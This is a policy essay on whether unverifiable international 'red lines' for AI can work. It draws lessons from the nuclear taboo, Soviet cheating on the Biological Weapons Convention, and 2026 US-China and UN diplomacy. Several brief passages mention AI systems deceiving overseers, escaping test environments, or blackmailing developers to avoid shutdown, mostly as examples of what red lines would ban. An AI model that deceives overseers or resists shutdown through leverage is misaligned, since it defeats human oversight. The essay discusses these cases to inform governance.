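The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. The United States did not use them in Vietnam or in the 1991 Gulf War, though neither opponent had any. Tannenwald concludes from government records that American leaders increasingly saw using nuclear weapons as unacceptable, and that even officials who disagreed had to take that view into account. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, Schelling stressed that people treat even the smallest nuclear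 weapon as different in kind from the largest conventional one, so the rule against nuclear weapons is another "no gas" rule.

Other scholars doubt that the taboo is so strong. T. V. Paul prefers to call it a tradition, which leaders keep partly because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a dangerous precedent. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60 percent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to avoid a ground war expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers. This result suggests that the norm depends heavily on leaders, though a survey about an imaginary war may not predict what a president would do.

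The comparison between the nuclear norm and an AI red line is weakest on detection. Everyone would know if a country used a nuclear weapon in war, but regulators could not condemn a model for misleading them if they never found out. The nuclear norm also grew out of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which showed the world what the norm was meant to prevent.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on one AI red line that neither can check. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment limits how people use AI, but it shows how two rivals can word an unverifiable promise. The presidents did not define "human control" or provide for inspections, and neither military is likely to let the other examine its nuclear command software.

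The promise required little change from the United States, because it had adopted a similar policy in 2022. Both governments also have a strong reason to keep it, since no leader wants a software error to start a nuclear war. The statement is therefore a good example of a focal point, but it is weak evidence that norms can restrain a government that would gain by cheating.

Even this simple line leaves room for argument. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. According to published accounts, a few officers in a bunker could launch the missiles once someone had activated the system and its sensors had detected nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with commanders. The officers would still make the final decision, but only after the sensors had indicated that war had begun. Two governments could honestly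 disagree about whether such a system keeps the decision under human control.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Global Call's organizers cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that enemies can cooperate despite their distrust. The treaty's history is also a strong argument against relying on a promise that no one checks. It took effect in 1975 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

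The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and signed it in 1972, but soon afterward began a major expansion of its weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that looked like a civilian drug developer. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

Even a violation that kills dozens of people can remain in dispute for years. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible. His team could not visit the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. They traced the victims' movements and found that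 most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

The lack of inspections also let Soviet scientists believe that the United States was cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans had a secret program of their own. He changed his mind after touring American sites in late 1991. Even if both sides would prefer to keep a norm, each may break it because it assumes the other already has.

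The treaty was still useful once the evidence came out. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the program. The British and American governments confronted Moscow in 1990 and got access to several sites the next year, and President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the program in 1992. Without the treaty, the two governments could have called the program dangerous but not illegal. But the evidence came about 15 years too late, and the US government says Russia still has an offensive biological weapons program.

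A secret AI project could need far fewer people than Biopreparat did, so governments that count on a defector might have to wait even longer for one.

### Vague promises and one-sided restraint

A norm can be so vague that everyone complies with it. The Global Call's organizers say the UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005 established "a crucial global norm". The declaration calls on states to ban human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Only 84 countries voted for it; 34 voted against and 37 abstained. Britain voted against it and continued to allow embryo cloning for medical research. A supporter of such research could argue that it was compatible with human dignity and so outside the ban.

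Unchecked promises also tend to restrain the people most likely to keep them. A company whose employees can talk to journalists risks more by breaking a norm than a secret laboratory whose staff would go to prison for speaking out. The organizers cite the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines as proof that smaller countries can create binding law without the great powers. But Russia never joined it and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since decided to leave the treaty, saying they could not give up a weapon that Russia might use against them.

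A third danger is that a symbolic agreement takes the place of a practical one. Once governments have signed something, they can claim to have dealt with the problem. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over a system of inspections from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The treaty still has no inspectors, half a century after it took effect.

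The history of chemical weapons gives some reason to hope that checks can come later. Governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention partly because they had set aside the harder question of inspecting chemical factories. But they also promised in the treaty to keep negotiating a chemical ban, and the ban they eventually agreed on has inspectors. An AI norm could include a similar promise, with a deadline for proposing ways to check compliance. It should also state that it does not replace any narrower rule that inspectors can already enforce.

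A drafter can reduce the first two problems by writing the norm for people who have the facts. For example, the norm could read, "Anyone who learns that an AI system has misled the people overseeing it must tell them at once, and nobody may use the system until they approve it again." An employee could apply this without measuring how often the system lies. If someone later leaked the company's messages, an investigator could compare the date a manager learned of the deception with the dates people used the system. Someone would still have to judge whether the system had misled anyone or had only made a mistake.

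The norm should also specify the response to a violation. Governments might agree in advance that a state exposed for hiding one must open the site to inspectors within a week or lose access to imported AI chips. They would still argue about the evidence, but they would not have to negotiate a penalty during a crisis. A penalty is useful only if the states that control the chip supply are willing to impose it on themselves and their allies, which is doubtful.

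### The case for an unspecific call

Critics of the Global Call object that even the example red lines on its website don't make clear what would count as crossing them. For instance, some AI systems may already help people work on weapons, so it is unclear when the line on weapons would be crossed. The critics also worry that signatories have endorsed different things without realizing it.

The organizers reply that scientists and diplomats should work out the specific lines together. Supporters add that the world can set a threshold without first discovering a natural one. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants choose an acceptable probability of disaster, and the exact figure matters less than having one. A technical body could choose similar figures for AI and revise them as the science improves.

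Leaving out the details also made it easier for rivals to sign. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security, the Chinese AI company Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of AI. Some of them would probably not have signed a text that set a limit on training compute or hacking ability.

This is a good defense of the Call as a way to start negotiations, but it does not make the Call a norm. Its signatories are like people who have agreed to meet in New York without choosing a place. The Call forbids nothing in particular, so an employee who wants to refuse an assignment cannot cite it.

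### Diplomacy as the deadline arrives

The Global Call asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, and with less than four weeks left they have not done so. The organizers had hoped that countries would endorse the first red lines at India's AI summit in February and define a fuller list at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. They had also hoped that by the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would consider a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing governments would start negotiating.

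In the days before the Geneva meeting, the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) urged governments to include red lines in the official outcome. The group, which campaigns for human rights in technology policy, wanted bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems. These are mostly limits on how people use AI and have little in common with the Beijing list, so campaigners who all ask for "red lines" may want different treaties.

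On September 7 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on countries that develop AI or supply its industry to agree on international red lines. He said that an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its test environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A company could record both events, so a ban on them would be easier to apply than a ban on seeking power. But a drafter would still have to decide whether a model has "escaped" when someone left the internet connection open by mistake, as in Anthropic's incidents.

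The American government opposes a global agreement. On September 22 President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Still, speakers from 128 delegations mentioned AI in that year's General Assembly debate, up from five delegations four years earlier.

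Washington has been more willing to deal with Beijing directly. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, a Chinese spokesman confirmed (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). After their September summit in Washington, the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

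The incident channel could help governments respond to an obvious violation, since each side could warn the other before rumors spread. But neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide for itself whether an incident is serious enough to report.

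The two governments use different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text about "SI incidents" and a Chinese one about "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", which the Trump administration uses to mean AI in general. The MIRI researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far smarter than people, so a treaty that banned it without defining it could be read as covering anything from those systems alone to all AI.

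The latest US-China promise concerns military decisions. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), mentions keeping AI under human control but not military decisions. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

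Bessent's wording would let a government say that a human was involved even if one officer approved 500 targets in a 12-hour shift, with less than a minute and a half for each. The government could also call almost any single strike too small to be a "major" operation. As a norm, the promise might still give a military lawyer grounds to object to a fully automatic weapon, but only if both governments publish it and tell their armed forces to follow it.

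On November 24 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council to support common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks, and independent oversight. His request for common baselines shows how little the Geneva meeting had settled. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also said humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wants a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. That target falls almost a year after the Global Call's deadline. Guterres's term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

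Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish a joint text of the Shenzhen promise there, which would at least show whether they had agreed to the same thing.
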